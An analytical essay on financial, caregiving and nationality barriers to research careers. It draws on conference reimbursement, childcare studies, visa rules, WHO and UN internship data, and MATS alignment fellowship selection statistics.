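The main US government scheme for paid undergraduate research supports several thousand students a year, out of millions studying science and engineering, and has faced repeated cuts. It also reaches few students at community colleges, who make up nearly half of American undergraduates. Many of these students work full time and would need enough pay to replace their wages. Because their colleges do little research, they would also need someone to tell them that the places exist.

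### Conference trips and late refunds

Researchers become known at conferences, and *Enhancing Conference Participation to Bridge the Diversity Gap* (2019) treats that recognition as critical to getting a stable post in astronomy. Universities often have money for students to attend, but many reimburse them only after the trip. *Ten Simple Rules for Attending Your First Conference* (2021) says students may need to put flights and hotels on their own credit card and submit the receipts.

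One British doctoral student, writing in LSE's *Reimbursement culture and widening participation in academia* (2019), had won funding to cover a research trip and a conference that together cost about £1,500. None of it would arrive until the student had paid for everything and produced receipts. Borrowing £1,500 for four months on a credit card charging 24% a year would cost about £120 in interest. A grant that refunds only receipted expenses would leave the student to pay that interest, so the same award is worth less to someone without savings. A stipend paid in arrears creates the same problem.

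Small Pond Science's *Conference travel awards that you can’t apply for until after the travel* (2016) describes a riskier kind of grant, for which students can apply only once they are home, with no guarantee of success. Such grants are effectively unavailable to students without the savings to pay for the trip first.

*Financial Barriers to Success* (Houkes and Cirillo, 2025) surveyed 96 current and recent graduate students in American biological anthropology. About 62% had paid more than half of their conference costs themselves, and 65% had used credit or loans to attend. Although 89% said a supervisor had encouraged or pressed them to go to conferences, 68% had turned down at least one useful conference because of the cost. Most were also reluctant to discuss money with their advisers, so advisers may not know why a student missed a conference.

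Houkes and Cirillo recruited people through a mailing list and Facebook groups, and students with money troubles were probably more eager to answer. Houkes and Cirillo also didn't ask about family background, so their survey shows that cost stops many students but not whether it stops poorer ones more often.

Late refunds are one of the easier barriers to remove. In *Reimbursing students is not okay* (Small Pond Science, 2018), a professor describes paying for students' flights and hotels personally and waiting for the refund, but acknowledges that many colleagues can't afford to. It makes more sense for the institution to pay upfront. *Bringing together African & European research communities with an inclusive astronomy conference* (2024) describes a conference whose host university booked travel and accommodation directly. Participants with full funding had to pay upfront only for visas,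 insurance and local transport. Even these smaller refunds caused trouble, because some participants had no bank account to receive them and the organisers learned of this too late to arrange another method.

### New parents in science and engineering

In the best-known study of parenthood and scientific careers, the sociologists Erin Cech and Mary Blair-Loy used US government surveys to follow people who had no children and were working full time in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) in 2003. Inside Higher Ed reports that they compared 841 people who had or adopted a first child between the first two rounds of the survey with 3,365 who were still childless in 2010.

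*The Price of Parenting in STEM*, a UC San Diego summary of study results, reports that 43% of mothers and 23% of fathers had left full-time STEM work within four to seven years of their child's arrival. Both rates were higher than among otherwise similar people without children, but some of that group left too, so parenthood can't account for the whole 43%.

Some parents who leave full-time STEM work stay in the field part time. According to Stanford's *How to Keep Parents From Fleeing STEM Careers*, 11% of new mothers moved to part-time STEM jobs, about a quarter of those who left full-time ones. Another 15% stopped paid work, at least for a while. Only 3% of fathers stopped work, and 2% went part time within STEM. Most of the fathers who left took full-time jobs in other fields, perhaps for better pay or shorter hours. Few parents who left the STEM workforce had returned by the time their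 children started school.

Only about 10% of the study's participants were academics, and the data predate the spread of remote work. Someone already tired of engineering may also decide it is a good time to start a family.

Researchers disagree about whether these departures are free choices. Stephen Ceci, a psychologist at Cornell, has argued that women's life choices, "whether voluntary or constrained", explain more of their under-representation in science than bias does. Jessi Smith, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, objects that parents hardly have a choice when childcare is very expensive and the only alternative to a punishing job is to go part time or quit. Their positions are closer than they look, since Ceci also wants better leave and more flexible grants.

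### Does local childcare make a difference?

Li (2026), in *Scientist Mothers Working in Childcare Deserts Are Less Likely to Attain Tenure*, linked childcare supply to surveys of 12,629 scientists who earned American doctorates between 1997 and 2014 and then worked at US universities or research institutions. More than half of them worked in a childcare desert, a neighbourhood where supply is below a third of estimated demand. The lower likelihood of tenure among mothers in these areas suggests that preference alone doesn't explain why mothers leave, since the number of nurseries near their work should then make little difference to their careers.

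Li's estimates imply that, at any given point in their careers, mothers working in deserts were about 24% less likely to get tenure (a permanent post) than mothers working elsewhere. Working in a desert made no clear difference for fathers or people without children. Women's chances of tenure also didn't vary with the local supply of workers in healthcare, shops or restaurants, so the result doesn't just reflect generally poor local services.

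The study is correlational, and mothers set on tenure might seek out universities with good childcare. However, parents and childless scientists were about equally likely to work in childcare deserts, which makes this explanation less plausible. Li also had no data on care by grandparents, other relatives or home-based childminders.

Shorter hours explain some of the gap in tenure. In childcare deserts, mothers lost about 2.4 more hours of work a week than fathers did. But a gap remained among people who worked the same hours. Li suggests that unreliable care may also push mothers to work at bad times of day, interrupt them more often and make it harder to coordinate with colleagues.

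### Moving house and short contracts

Academics often have to move for a job, and a partner's career makes this harder for women on average. Among the scientists with partners in Li's study, 83.5% of the women had a partner who worked full time, compared with 52.3% of the men. A woman who accepts a post in another city is therefore more likely than a man to have to ask her partner to give up a full-time job, or else run two homes.

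*Leaving Academia* covers 4,425 partners of academics, 955 of whom had wanted or started an academic career and abandoned it. About a third of those 955 did so to put their partner's academic career first, to meet family responsibilities, or both. The rest gave it up for professional reasons, such as a more attractive job elsewhere. The figures don't show how many faced a move, so they can't show how often one person's relocation ends a partner's academic career.

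Short contracts cause a different problem, because the right to paid leave often depends on having an ordinary job. In Italy, employed mothers get five months of paid maternity leave. But when a doctoral student has a baby, the university suspends her scholarship and extends her enrolment, according to *The best time to become a parent*. She eventually receives the same total, but the payments stop when the baby arrives. A fellowship that lets parents pause their work creates the same problem if it also pauses their stipend.

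It's less clear that short contracts themselves drive women out. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) finds no evidence that women leave astronomy faster than men during the postdoctoral stage, when jobs are usually fixed-term. Women are more likely to leave at the next stage, when universities hire professors. Perhaps many people put up with insecurity for a few years and leave when another move or contract would clash with having a family.

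Most of this research is about caring for children. Cech and Blair-Loy studied first-time parents, and Li measured childcare, so neither study covers people looking after an ill parent or a disabled partner. *Sticky steps and the gender gap* cites a European study of all kinds of caregiving in six countries. That study identified caregiving during postdoctoral and early faculty posts as the major barrier to keeping women in science. Carers of adults may find fixed dates especially difficult, since a parent's illness can begin without warning and last for an unpredictable length of time.

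### Paying for care

Suppose two people on the same programme each receive $3,000 a month and spend $2,000 of it on rent, food and other basics. One has no dependants and saves the remaining $1,000. The other pays $1,083 for childcare, the median reported by the Federal Reserve, and is $83 short every month. Even if she was already paying for childcare out of her salary, she has less money to cover it if the stipend is lower than that salary.

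A care allowance would cover parents' childcare bills for less money than a higher stipend for everyone. In a group of twenty where three parents each pay $1,083 a month for childcare, raising everyone's stipend by that amount would cost $21,660 a month, while paying only the three childcare bills would cost $3,249.

*Recommendations for Planning Inclusive Astronomy Conferences* (2020) notes that two of the main US science funders, NASA and the National Science Foundation, did not let conference organisers spend grants on care for participants' dependants. It suggests that organisers share details of local care providers and let people take part remotely. A list of providers helps only those who can pay, and people who take part remotely avoid the trip but miss most of the chances to meet others.

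The Politecnico di Milano, an Italian technical university, gives mothers on its faculty a research budget when they return from maternity leave, according to *The Cultural and Social Challenge of Promoting the Professional Value of Motherhood*. This could help a professor restart her laboratory, but it doesn't pay for childcare, and it doesn't help students or volunteers, who have no faculty post to return to.

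A childcare allowance only helps parents who can find childcare. In 2024 Li collected waiting times from 157 childcare centres at or linked to the 50 American institutions that spend most on research. Almost half reported an average wait of one to two years, and another 27% two to three years. Someone who learns in November that she has a place on a twelve-week fellowship starting in January has little chance of getting her child into one of these centres. She would need a nanny, a relative who can travel with her, or a programme that reserves childcare places in advance. For short programmes, it may be better to fund whatever care a participant already has, including a relative's train fare, than to pay only for licensed childcare. That would also help people who care for adults.

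Universities and governments have tried several ways to increase the supply of childcare. Li mentions on-site centres, emergency care for days when usual arrangements fail, tax credits in Louisiana and free universal childcare in New Mexico, but says it is still unclear which works best. Her results suggest that more childcare places near work might help mothers get tenure, but confirming this would require a study of what happens when new centres open.

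### What part-time places can and can't do

A part-time place helps someone whose main problem is scheduling. A parent can work while a child is at school, and a carer can keep certain days free for hospital appointments. If the place is also remote, neither has to move, so the parent can stay near grandparents who help with childcare.

Working part-time can make a carer's money problems worse. In a hypothetical 480-hour programme that pays $20 an hour, someone who works 40 hours a week finishes in twelve weeks with $9,600. If her living costs are $500 a week, she has $3,600 left for care. At 20 hours a week, she earns the same $9,600 over twenty-four weeks, but her living costs rise to $12,000, leaving her $2,400 short before she pays for any care. A participant without dependants could do other paid work in the remaining twenty hours, but a carer needs that time for caring.

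Part-time work may also disadvantage people later. STEM employers typically pay part-timers substantially less per hour than full-timers and offer them fewer benefits and less chance of promotion, according to *Parenthood contributes to gender imbalance in STEM employment* (2019). Selectors who compare people's yearly output will favour those who worked full time, unless they allow for hours. But such allowances can backfire. Smith told Inside Higher Ed that when academics pause the countdown to a tenure decision after having a child, colleagues sometimes hold the "extra year" against them.

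Parents don't always work part time by choice. In Li's data, working in a childcare desert raised the likelihood of later having a part-time university job by about four percentage points more for mothers than for fathers. Some of these mothers might have chosen full-time work if they could have found a nursery place.

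## How does nationality limit who can take part?

Someone with savings and no caring duties may still be unable to join a programme because of their citizenship or where they live. People often use "nationality" to refer to four different obstacles. Citizenship determines whether someone needs a visa to enter a country. Many people who can visit a country still lack work authorisation, which is legal permission to do paid work there. Country of residence determines whether a funder can send someone money. Local income determines how affordable a flight or a month's rent abroad is.

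The table applies the rules in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* and those of MATS and Anthropic to four invented applicants, each of whom may work only in the country where they are a citizen or have settled.

| | MATS in Berkeley | Anthropic's fellowship | BlueDot's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen living in India | Needs a US visa | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Indian citizen settled in Britain | Needs a US visa | Eligible | Eligible |
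| British citizen living in India | Needs a US visa | Eligible after moving back to Britain | Not eligible |
| Brazilian citizen living in Brazil | Needs a US visa | Not eligible | Eligible |

### Visas and permission to work

MATS sponsors J-1 exchange visitor visas for Berkeley, but an applicant must also convince a US consular officer. She must attend an interview at a US embassy or consulate outside the country, according to Berkeley Lab's *Applying for a Visa*. UC Santa Cruz says she must also show that her stay is temporary, that she has money for her expenses, and that she has "compelling social and economic ties" abroad. A MATS stipend and free housing should help with the money. The ties may be harder to prove for a 23-year-old who rents a room and has left her job to study, especially as many alignment jobs are in the US, which she must promise to leave. She also has to get the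 visa quickly, because MATS sends its offers nine to eleven weeks before the programme starts.

Sponsorship may not help people of some nationalities. A US presidential proclamation in June 2025 suspended J-1 visas, with some exceptions, for citizens of 19 countries, including Iran and Venezuela. A second proclamation that December extended the restrictions to more countries, including Nigeria. These lists can change between a programme's application deadline and its first day.

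MATS tells fellows who have trouble getting a US visa that it can probably host them in London. But it offers no visa support there, so the London option mainly helps people who can already stay in Britain or can arrange a visa themselves. J-1 holders also can't do the programme part-time in the US. If MATS let a mother work 20 hours a week, she could do so in Berkeley if she were American, but would have to take part remotely or from Britain if she were Brazilian and needed a J-1.

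For the groups that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic's fellowship required fellows to already have permission to work full time in the US, the UK or Canada, and to be in that country for the whole four months. Anthropic did not sponsor visas, and it was still advertising the same rule in July 2026. Sponsoring a visa for such a short stay may be impractical for a company, though MATS, which describes itself as a scientific and educational programme, does so for twelve-week stays.

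Anthropic sponsors visas for full-time staff, but many people reach those jobs through the fellowship. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have been fellows since early 2025 and that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company. A Kenyan engineer could therefore get a visa as an employee but not as a fellow, even though the company would have assessed her ability during the fellowship.

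Immigration law can apply to unpaid work too. The UN Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN agencies operate, does not pay its interns in Geneva, but it warns that foreigners may need work authorisation as well as a visa.

### Where funders can send money

BlueDot Impact gives career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full time into AI safety or biosecurity. It has awarded 84, averaging about $63,000, but it cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including Russia, Iran, Venezuela, China and India. China and India together have more than a third of the world's people.

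This restriction depends on where the money is sent, so an Indian citizen in London can apply but a British citizen in Bangalore can't. BlueDot also can't fund anyone if that would breach sanctions, which may depend on who the person is as well as where they live. BlueDot doesn't explain why each country is on the list. Sanctions probably account for Iran and North Korea but not India, where the problem may be India's own controls on foreign donations. An Indian applicant could in theory move abroad to receive the grant, but would need a visa.

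Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* accepts applicants from any country and covers degrees, independent study and unpaid internships, among other things. An applicant in Delhi can therefore apply there even though BlueDot can't pay her. Sanctions presumably still prevent some payments.

One past recipient, Cecil Abungu, used a first grant in 2020 to move from constitutional law into AI governance. A second has supported his doctorate at Cambridge while he works with ILINA, a programme that builds capacity for AI governance research in Africa. Abungu says that without it he would probably have had to take other work to pay for the doctorate. Supporting him has also helped create opportunities for newcomers who live far from London and Berkeley.

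### What a flight costs in local pay

In *Perspectives of a Nigerian former WHO-HQ intern* (Owaseye, 2015), a public health student describes winning a three-month internship in 2012 at the World Health Organization (WHO) headquarters in Geneva. He turned it down because he couldn't raise the money for travel and living costs, and asked for a later place to give himself more time. When WHO made a second offer, his parents found the money for the return flight, and he sold furniture and other household equipment to pay for his stay.

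An unpaid WHO internship of up to six months cost each intern about $6,540, according to a BBC report carried by Fijivillage. Someone who takes home $4,000 a month and saves a tenth of it would need a little over sixteen months to save that much, while someone who takes home $400 and saves the same share would need more than thirteen years. The lower earner may live comfortably at home, where rent and food are cheaper, but that doesn't help pay for a flight or a room in Geneva.

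MATS removes most of this problem by paying for travel and housing. Self-funded entry points don't cover these costs, and a $200 conference ticket alone would take half of the second person's monthly pay. But a small stipend buys more where prices are low, which may be why AI Safety Camp would reserve any late grant for participants in low-income countries.

### WHO before and after it paid interns

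WHO has published figures on its interns' countries of origin from before and after it started paying them. *Towards an equitable internship programme at WHO* (Barnett-Vanes, Feng and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 15% of interns at headquarters were from developing countries. In 2015, almost 60% of member states had no interns anywhere in the programme, including large economies such as Argentina and South Africa and poor countries such as Haiti and Liberia.

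Barnett-Vanes and colleagues blame both the lack of pay and the way WHO chose interns. Departments selected interns informally, without reading every application, which favoured candidates who already had contacts. Many interns also came through universities that had agreements with WHO and sent students regularly (Global Health NOW, *Interns future leaders not free labor*, 2018).

In May 2018, member states told WHO to offer interns financial help by 2020. They also set a target for at least half of interns to come from poorer countries by 2022, according to Geneva Graduate Institute's *The WHA resolution on the global internship programme* (2018). WHO's *Reforma del programa mundial de pasantías* (2023) reports that the share from low- and middle-income countries rose from 25.7% in 2018 to 29.5% in 2019 and 34.0% in 2020. The 2020 figure covers only part of the year because the pandemic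 stopped the programme in July.

The living allowance began in January 2020, so nearly half of this rise came before any intern received it. WHO also began giving interns free health and accident insurance in 2018, and in late 2019 it started advertising each internship separately, with its dates and duties. In its staff manual, WHO now tells managers to give priority to applicants from poorer and under-represented countries. Pay may well have helped, but the figures can't show how much.

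The allowance is also small. In 2023, it was at most a fifth of a reduced version of WHO's daily subsistence rate, minus any outside funding. WHO still warns interns that Geneva is expensive and rooms are hard to find. Some donors had contributed to travel costs for interns from poorer countries, but in 2023 WHO was still discussing whether to extend this help. The flight may therefore still be the main obstacle for someone in Owaseye's position.

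WHO missed the 2022 target, and its member states moved the deadline to the end of 2025 in the World Health Assembly's *Reform of the global internship programme* (2023). In an undated LinkedIn post reprinted by OncoDaily, WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, wrote that more than half of interns now come from poorer countries. If so, the share has roughly doubled since 2018, though a leader's post about his own organisation is weaker evidence than its annual statistics. The figure also wouldn't show that the new interns lack money, because it counts rich and poor interns from those countries alike.

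### A majority from developing countries, without pay

The UN Secretariat, the UN's central administration, paid its interns no stipend in 2022–23, yet 52.2% of them came from developing countries. It was the first time that interns from these countries were the majority, which United Nations (2025) attributes to targeted outreach and remote working.

Of 5,010 interns, 773 were Chinese and 348 were Kenyan. Without them, the developing countries' share would have fallen from a majority to about 38%, assuming the UN counted China as a developing country, as it usually does. India had 192 interns, fewer than Italy's 220, although India's population is about 24 times as large.

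These figures record interns' nationality, not where they lived. A Chinese student already at a university in New York counts as coming from a developing country, even though she doesn't need a flight. To help separate nationality from residence, Cazeau (2018), in *Review of Internship Programmes in the United Nations System*, recommended that agencies record each intern's university as well as country of origin.

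Kenya's high number probably reflects the large UN office in Nairobi, where 12% of the Secretariat's interns worked. A Kenyan intern there needs neither a visa nor a flight, and may be able to live with family. Moving internships closer to people could therefore remove several obstacles. But just over half of the Secretariat's interns were in New York or Geneva, and WHO's regional offices for Africa and South-East Asia together offered less than 4% of the organization's internships in 2015.

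The UN Secretary-General has proposed giving interns a stipend and covering their airfare and health insurance. This would cost $12–15 million a year, or roughly $4,600 to $5,800 per intern. A UN advisory committee recommended a three-year pilot starting in 2026, but in mid-2026 the Joint Inspection Unit was still advertising an unpaid internship in Geneva.

According to the Secretariat, applications to similar organisations rose by 10–50% after they began to pay, but that doesn't show where the extra applicants came from. The Secretariat already receives about 63 applications for each opening, from people in 185 countries, so a stipend might matter less for attracting applicants than for enabling those selected to accept.

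### What remote places solve

People who take part remotely don't need to pay for a flight or rent abroad, and they usually don't need a visa. This probably helps explain why SPAR, which is remote and unpaid, has had mentees in 55 countries. But some legal obstacles remain. Anthropic allows fellows to work remotely, but only from the US, the UK or Canada, so an engineer in Nairobi can't take part from home. A programme also can't pay remote participants in countries where it can't send money.

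The UN's figures also suggest that remote work alone may not bring in more people from poorer countries. In 2020–21, almost two-thirds of Secretariat interns worked entirely remotely, but Africa's share of interns fell from 12.9% to 10.5%, while the share from Western Europe, North America and other countries in the same UN group rose from 45.6% to 48.0%. Africa's share rose to 15.0% in 2022–23, when most interns worked in an office at least some of the time.

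The pandemic disrupted universities and recruitment as well as travel, so this isn't a clean test. But remote work probably wasn't the main reason interns from developing countries became the majority, because they were slightly more likely than interns overall to work in person. In 2022–23, 56.1% of them did so, compared with 54.3% of all interns.

Remote interns also need a computer, a good connection and money to live on. The UN's proposal would give them $500 for technology and half the stipend of an intern in the office they work for. Half of a New York stipend might buy more in Nairobi than the full amount would in New York. Swissinfo's *Are paid interns a sign of change at the WHO?* reports that in 2020 WHO was in a dispute over whether to pay interns working online from developing countries.

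WHO decided against remote internships during the pandemic, partly because it worried about equal access and interns' mental health. Since October 2022 it has required interns to work in an office, with regular personal contact with their supervisor and team. This may be better for those who get there, but it means interns again face the cost of flights and rent.

Whether someone can take part in MATS remotely depends mainly on the mentor. The programme's announcement for winter 2027 describes remote places as an option for "exceptional candidates", so applicants who can't travel may have to be stronger than those who can. Formal supervision should work fairly well at a distance, since it consists largely of a weekly mentor meeting of at least an hour, messages, and calls with a research manager. Informal daily contact with other fellows and people in the field is harder to replace. MATS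 considers it a core part of the programme, and Khvostov's account of entering AI safety from outside the English-speaking world suggests why missing it could matter later, when people look for introductions and jobs.

A short funded visit might provide some of this contact and cost much less than a three-month move. Coefficient Giving's career transition grant to Bryce Cai, a former start-up founder, covered a week at Constellation in Berkeley as well as his living expenses. A parent might manage one week away more easily than twelve, but many foreigners would need a visa even for a week.

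## Who applies to alignment programmes, and who gets in?

Women make up almost a third of applicants to MATS and are accepted at about the same rate as men. But no alignment programme appears to have published how many of its applicants come from poorer families or have caring duties, so outsiders can't tell directly whether self-funded entry keeps these people out. Better evidence exists on how MATS chooses its fellows, and it suggests several ways earlier unpaid work could help an applicant.

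### Where the figures come from

MATS's website gives the size of each cohort and some of what its fellows went on to do. Its *Summer 2025* page, for example, reports that 98 fellows worked with 57 mentors, but it doesn't break down either group by gender, age or background.

The most detailed figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May and hosted on a separate site. It analyses MATS's application records, with names removed, to help MATS design its next selection round. Much of the work was apparently done with an AI tool.

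These results are tentative, partly because the commentary sometimes contradicts the tables. The commentary says the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree grew, but the table shows it fell. It also says applicants with referees in government did worse than others, but the table shows they did better. The tables are safer to rely on because software presumably calculated them directly from the records, but nobody seems to have published a check of either the tables or the commentary.

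### Women apply less often but pass about as often

The table uses figures from the analysis of gender and race. "Passed" means mentors judged an applicant good enough for a place, although for the first two rounds this had to be estimated from other records.

| MATS round | Women among applicants who gave their gender | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 126 of 517 (24%) | 11.1% | 8.2% |
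| Summer 2025 | 228 of 845 (27%) | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Winter 2026 | 205 of 700 (29%) | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 430 of 1,373 (31%) | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Women did better than men in two rounds and worse in the other two. Across all four rounds, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In summer 2026, the margins of error overlapped widely, at 4.9% to 9.8% for women and 6.7% to 10.2% for men. Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants passed, too few to say much about.

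These figures exclude the around 40% of completed applications that have no gender recorded. If women are more or less willing than men to answer the question, their true share of applicants differs from the one in the table.

The share of women does seem to have risen. Men outnumbered women by 4.6 to one among applicants for the winter 2023–24 round, so about 18% were women. Established researchers are more heavily male. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers surveyed in spring 2024, of whom almost nine in ten were men. Nearly all of them were recruited through posts on two online forums, so the sample may not be typical.

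Unpaid entry is probably not the main reason for that imbalance, because AI research in general has a similar one. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers in which 10.4% of respondents were women. Alignment recruits heavily from AI researchers, so it would have few women even if every entry point paid well.

Applicants to MATS may include more women partly because the programme also covers policy. In two earlier rounds, women were more likely than men to be interested in AI governance, while men were more likely to want to study the inner workings of models. Policy applicants were less likely to get a place in summer 2026, so women could get in slightly less often overall even if mentors treated men and women alike within every subject.

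Pass rates also can't show whether a lack of free time for unpaid preparation stops more women than men from applying.

### Age and country

Most alignment researchers in the survey by Berg and colleagues were under 30. This could be because people with mortgages and children can't afford to enter the field, but a field that had only a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 would be young in any case. AI research as a whole is also young. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 68% of the AI researchers were 35 or younger. To separate these explanations, programmes would need to publish the ages of their applicants and of those they admit. MATS's applicant tables cover gender, race, education and student status, but not age.

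The figures on race support few conclusions, because many applicants in the winter 2026 round have no race recorded and most of the racial groups are small.

There is also little information on country. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed experts in AI safety and ethics, of whom 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe. Less than 9% were elsewhere, whereas in the other survey about 22% of AI researchers were outside those two regions, mostly in Asia. The gap fits with the visa and travel problems that people from poorer countries face. However, most of the experts were recruited from people who had attended one international conference, and the same problems keep people away from conferences. Experts also needed a published paper or a senior post to be included, which most newcomers don't have.

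SPAR's 309 mentees in 55 countries show that a remote programme can reach many places, but these totals don't show how evenly the mentees are spread. They would be the same if 255 mentees lived in the United States and one lived in each of the other 54 countries. MATS sponsors visas, so it must know which of its fellows need one, and counting fellows by country would take little extra work. Comparing applicants by country would be more useful still, because it could show whether people in India or Nigeria don't apply, don't get a place or can't take one up.

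### Class and caring duties

The closest thing to a measure of class comes from a survey of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many alignment researchers have come from this movement. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 17.2% of respondents were the first generation of their family to go to university. The share was 20.5% among respondents living in Britain and 11.5% among those in the United States, where 33% of students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college.

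Rethink Priorities warns against reading too much into this gap. The share of first-generation students has been falling in the United States, and some respondents living there studied elsewhere. Many respondents also went to elite universities, which admit fewer first-generation students (about 15% at Harvard). So most of the selection by class could have happened at university admission, before anyone considered an unpaid project. The survey is six years old, and most effective altruists don't work on alignment.

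It also asked how often money or job insecurity had been a major worry in respondents' families when they were children. A small minority answered "often" or "always". Other surveys don't ask this question, so there is no general-population figure for comparison. An anxious person may also remember more worry than a calm one from an equally poor home.

Programmes already ask their participants about other things. The ARENA bootcamp asked whether the course had left people better placed to contribute to AI safety, and *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* gives the average agreement as 9.1 out of 10. Programmes could also ask what applicants' parents did for a living, as British surveys of graduates do, by adding one question to a form.

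The answers would be most useful alongside figures for the people who could have applied. *Diversity of applications for Royal Society early-career fellowship programmes* (Royal Society, 2026) gives an example from Britain's national academy of sciences. In 2021, research the society had commissioned found that Black and minority ethnic researchers were under-represented among applicants for its fellowships. The society responded by creating a four-year fellowship to keep researchers from under-represented Black backgrounds in science.

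No alignment programme seems to publish anything on caring duties. MATS asks applicants about their availability, and may let people with urgent commitments arrive late or leave early. It will therefore hear from some carers, but not from those who don't apply because the programme is twelve weeks long and in Berkeley.

TARA is a 14-week part-time programme designed for people who can't interrupt a career or degree, or leave their families for months. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, a paper by its organisers, argues that many skilled engineers and researchers are "locked out" of full-time fellowships overseas. This is plausible, but the organisers were looking for money to run the programme again. The evidence would be stronger if they reported how many participants had turned down a full-time place, or would have applied for one had it been part-time.

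### How a paid programme can inherit a filter

Most people without savings could afford to accept a place at MATS, since it covers their living costs. But if its selectors prefer applicants with alignment experience, they can still favour people who could afford the earlier unpaid stages of entering the field, even without knowing anything about applicants' finances.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and selection had three stages, according to the analysis. MATS used AI to remove applicants who clearly fell short, and then to score the rest. On the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, these scores fed into a composite score, and the top 600 or so applicants advanced. Mentors then ranked the applicants who had chosen their projects, and MATS made about 120 offers.

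Research skills made up 50% of the composite, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Before adding the scores, MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had chosen, by 0.85 if adjacent, and by 0.60 if distant.

Suppose three applicants each score 3 on all three components, and differ only in how relevant their experience is.

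| Experience | Research skills | Technical execution | Soft skills | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 × 3 × 1.0 = 1.50 | 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | 3.00 |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 = 1.28 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 2.78 |
| Distant | 0.50 × 3 × 0.60 = 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 2.40 |

The applicant with distant experience loses a fifth of the composite. To catch up through research skills alone, they would need a raw score of 5 instead of 3. The gap of 0.6 is large for this round, in which the average composite was 1.93 for people who had applied to MATS before and 1.51 for those who hadn't, a difference of 0.42.

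A doctoral student in machine learning could get the full 1.0 multiplier through research that a university paid for, since the multiplier doesn't reward unpaid work as such. A structural engineer who wants to change fields has fewer options, and may need to spend evenings on a SPAR project or on replicating papers to move from "distant" to "adjacent" or "direct". How quickly the engineer can do this depends partly on family money. So although MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, applicants without it could still lose points.

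### Referees and second attempts

Applicants could name up to two referees. An applicant counted as ranked if at least one mentor's project put them on its list. Of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, 19.6% were ranked, compared with 7.2% of everyone else.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. "Everyone else" includes 412 people with no references on record, many of whom were probably out of the process before they had to supply any. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, but applicants with a referee at a safety organisation were still more than twice as likely as those with other referees to be ranked.

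Some people get such a referee through a job or a paid fellowship. An obvious alternative for a newcomer is an unpaid project supervised by a working researcher. Suppose 1,000 people from richer families and 1,000 equally able people from poorer families apply, and 30% of the richer group but 10% of the poorer group have a referee at a safety organisation. At the rates above, mentors would rank about 121 applicants from the richer group and 100 from the poorer one.

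That gap is noticeable but not overwhelming, and it rests on the assumption that the reference alone causes it. People with such referees probably have other strengths too. Among empirical-track applicants who reached the last stage, having such a referee only weakly predicted who would be ranked. On the other hand, the example leaves out the relevance multiplier and everyone who gave up before applying.

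People who had applied to MATS before also did better. According to the analysis, mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Repeat applicants made up about a quarter of all applicants but nearly half of those ranked.

The table doesn't really support the commentary's claim that most of this advantage comes from the early stages. Among applicants who reached the last stage of the empirical track, 25.9% of returning applicants were ranked, compared with 14.6% of first-timers. Returning applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be ranked at this stage, down from 2.4 times in the whole pool, but the gap in percentage points was wider. Mentors seem to have preferred them even after the early stages had removed the weaker applications.

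Returning applicants may have become better researchers, or learned how to fill in the form. Those with little hope of getting in may also not have reapplied. Money could play a part, because MATS runs about two rounds a year, and someone who has left a job to study needs enough money to live on for another six months while waiting for the next round. But people can also reapply while working full time. Applicants were asked only whether they had applied before, so the records don't show what they did in between or who paid for it.

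### Skill or spare time?

Some people can't spare the time for an unpaid project, but doing one may make an applicant better at research. If so, selectors who reward such projects are choosing well, at least from their own point of view.

The winter 2026 round provides some weak evidence on this. After the programme had begun, mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows who had a referee at a safety organisation, and 7.31 to the 54 who didn't. In a test on 59 fellows, adding information about the referee to the reviewers' scores didn't improve predictions of these ratings. However, all these fellows had been admitted. Those without such a referee had presumably impressed the selectors in some other way, so the difference in skill could be larger among all applicants.

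Selectors can also rely on a poor predictor of performance. MATS used a general programming test, CodeSignal, in several rounds. High scorers were considerably more likely to get in, but the analysis found almost no relationship between participants' scores and mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because so few low scorers were admitted. People without much free time may also struggle to practise for such a test.

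Applications as a whole were a limited guide to how fellows would perform. In three earlier rounds, the information in them accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. It was unclear whether the relevance multiplier improved on this, because the summer 2026 fellows had not yet been rated when the analysis was published.

The number of kinds of earlier AI safety activity that applicants listed, such as courses, research programmes and work for organisations, barely predicted whether they were ranked. If one picked a ranked and an unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have the higher count about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. This counts against the idea that applicants can get ahead by accumulating unpaid programmes. The length of time applicants had been involved in AI safety was a slightly better predictor, at about 60%.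 Both measures are crude, because the count treats a weekend course and a year of research as equal, and neither measure separates paid from unpaid work.

Knowing how people in the field think was more useful. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, to check whether they wanted to work on AI safety for the right reasons, and scored their answers by how closely they matched a reference ranking. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. A newcomer could probably learn the expected answer on a free course, which costs far less than three months of unpaid research. But the question may favour people who already have friends in the field, and could count against someone with good reasons for disagreeing about which risks matter most.

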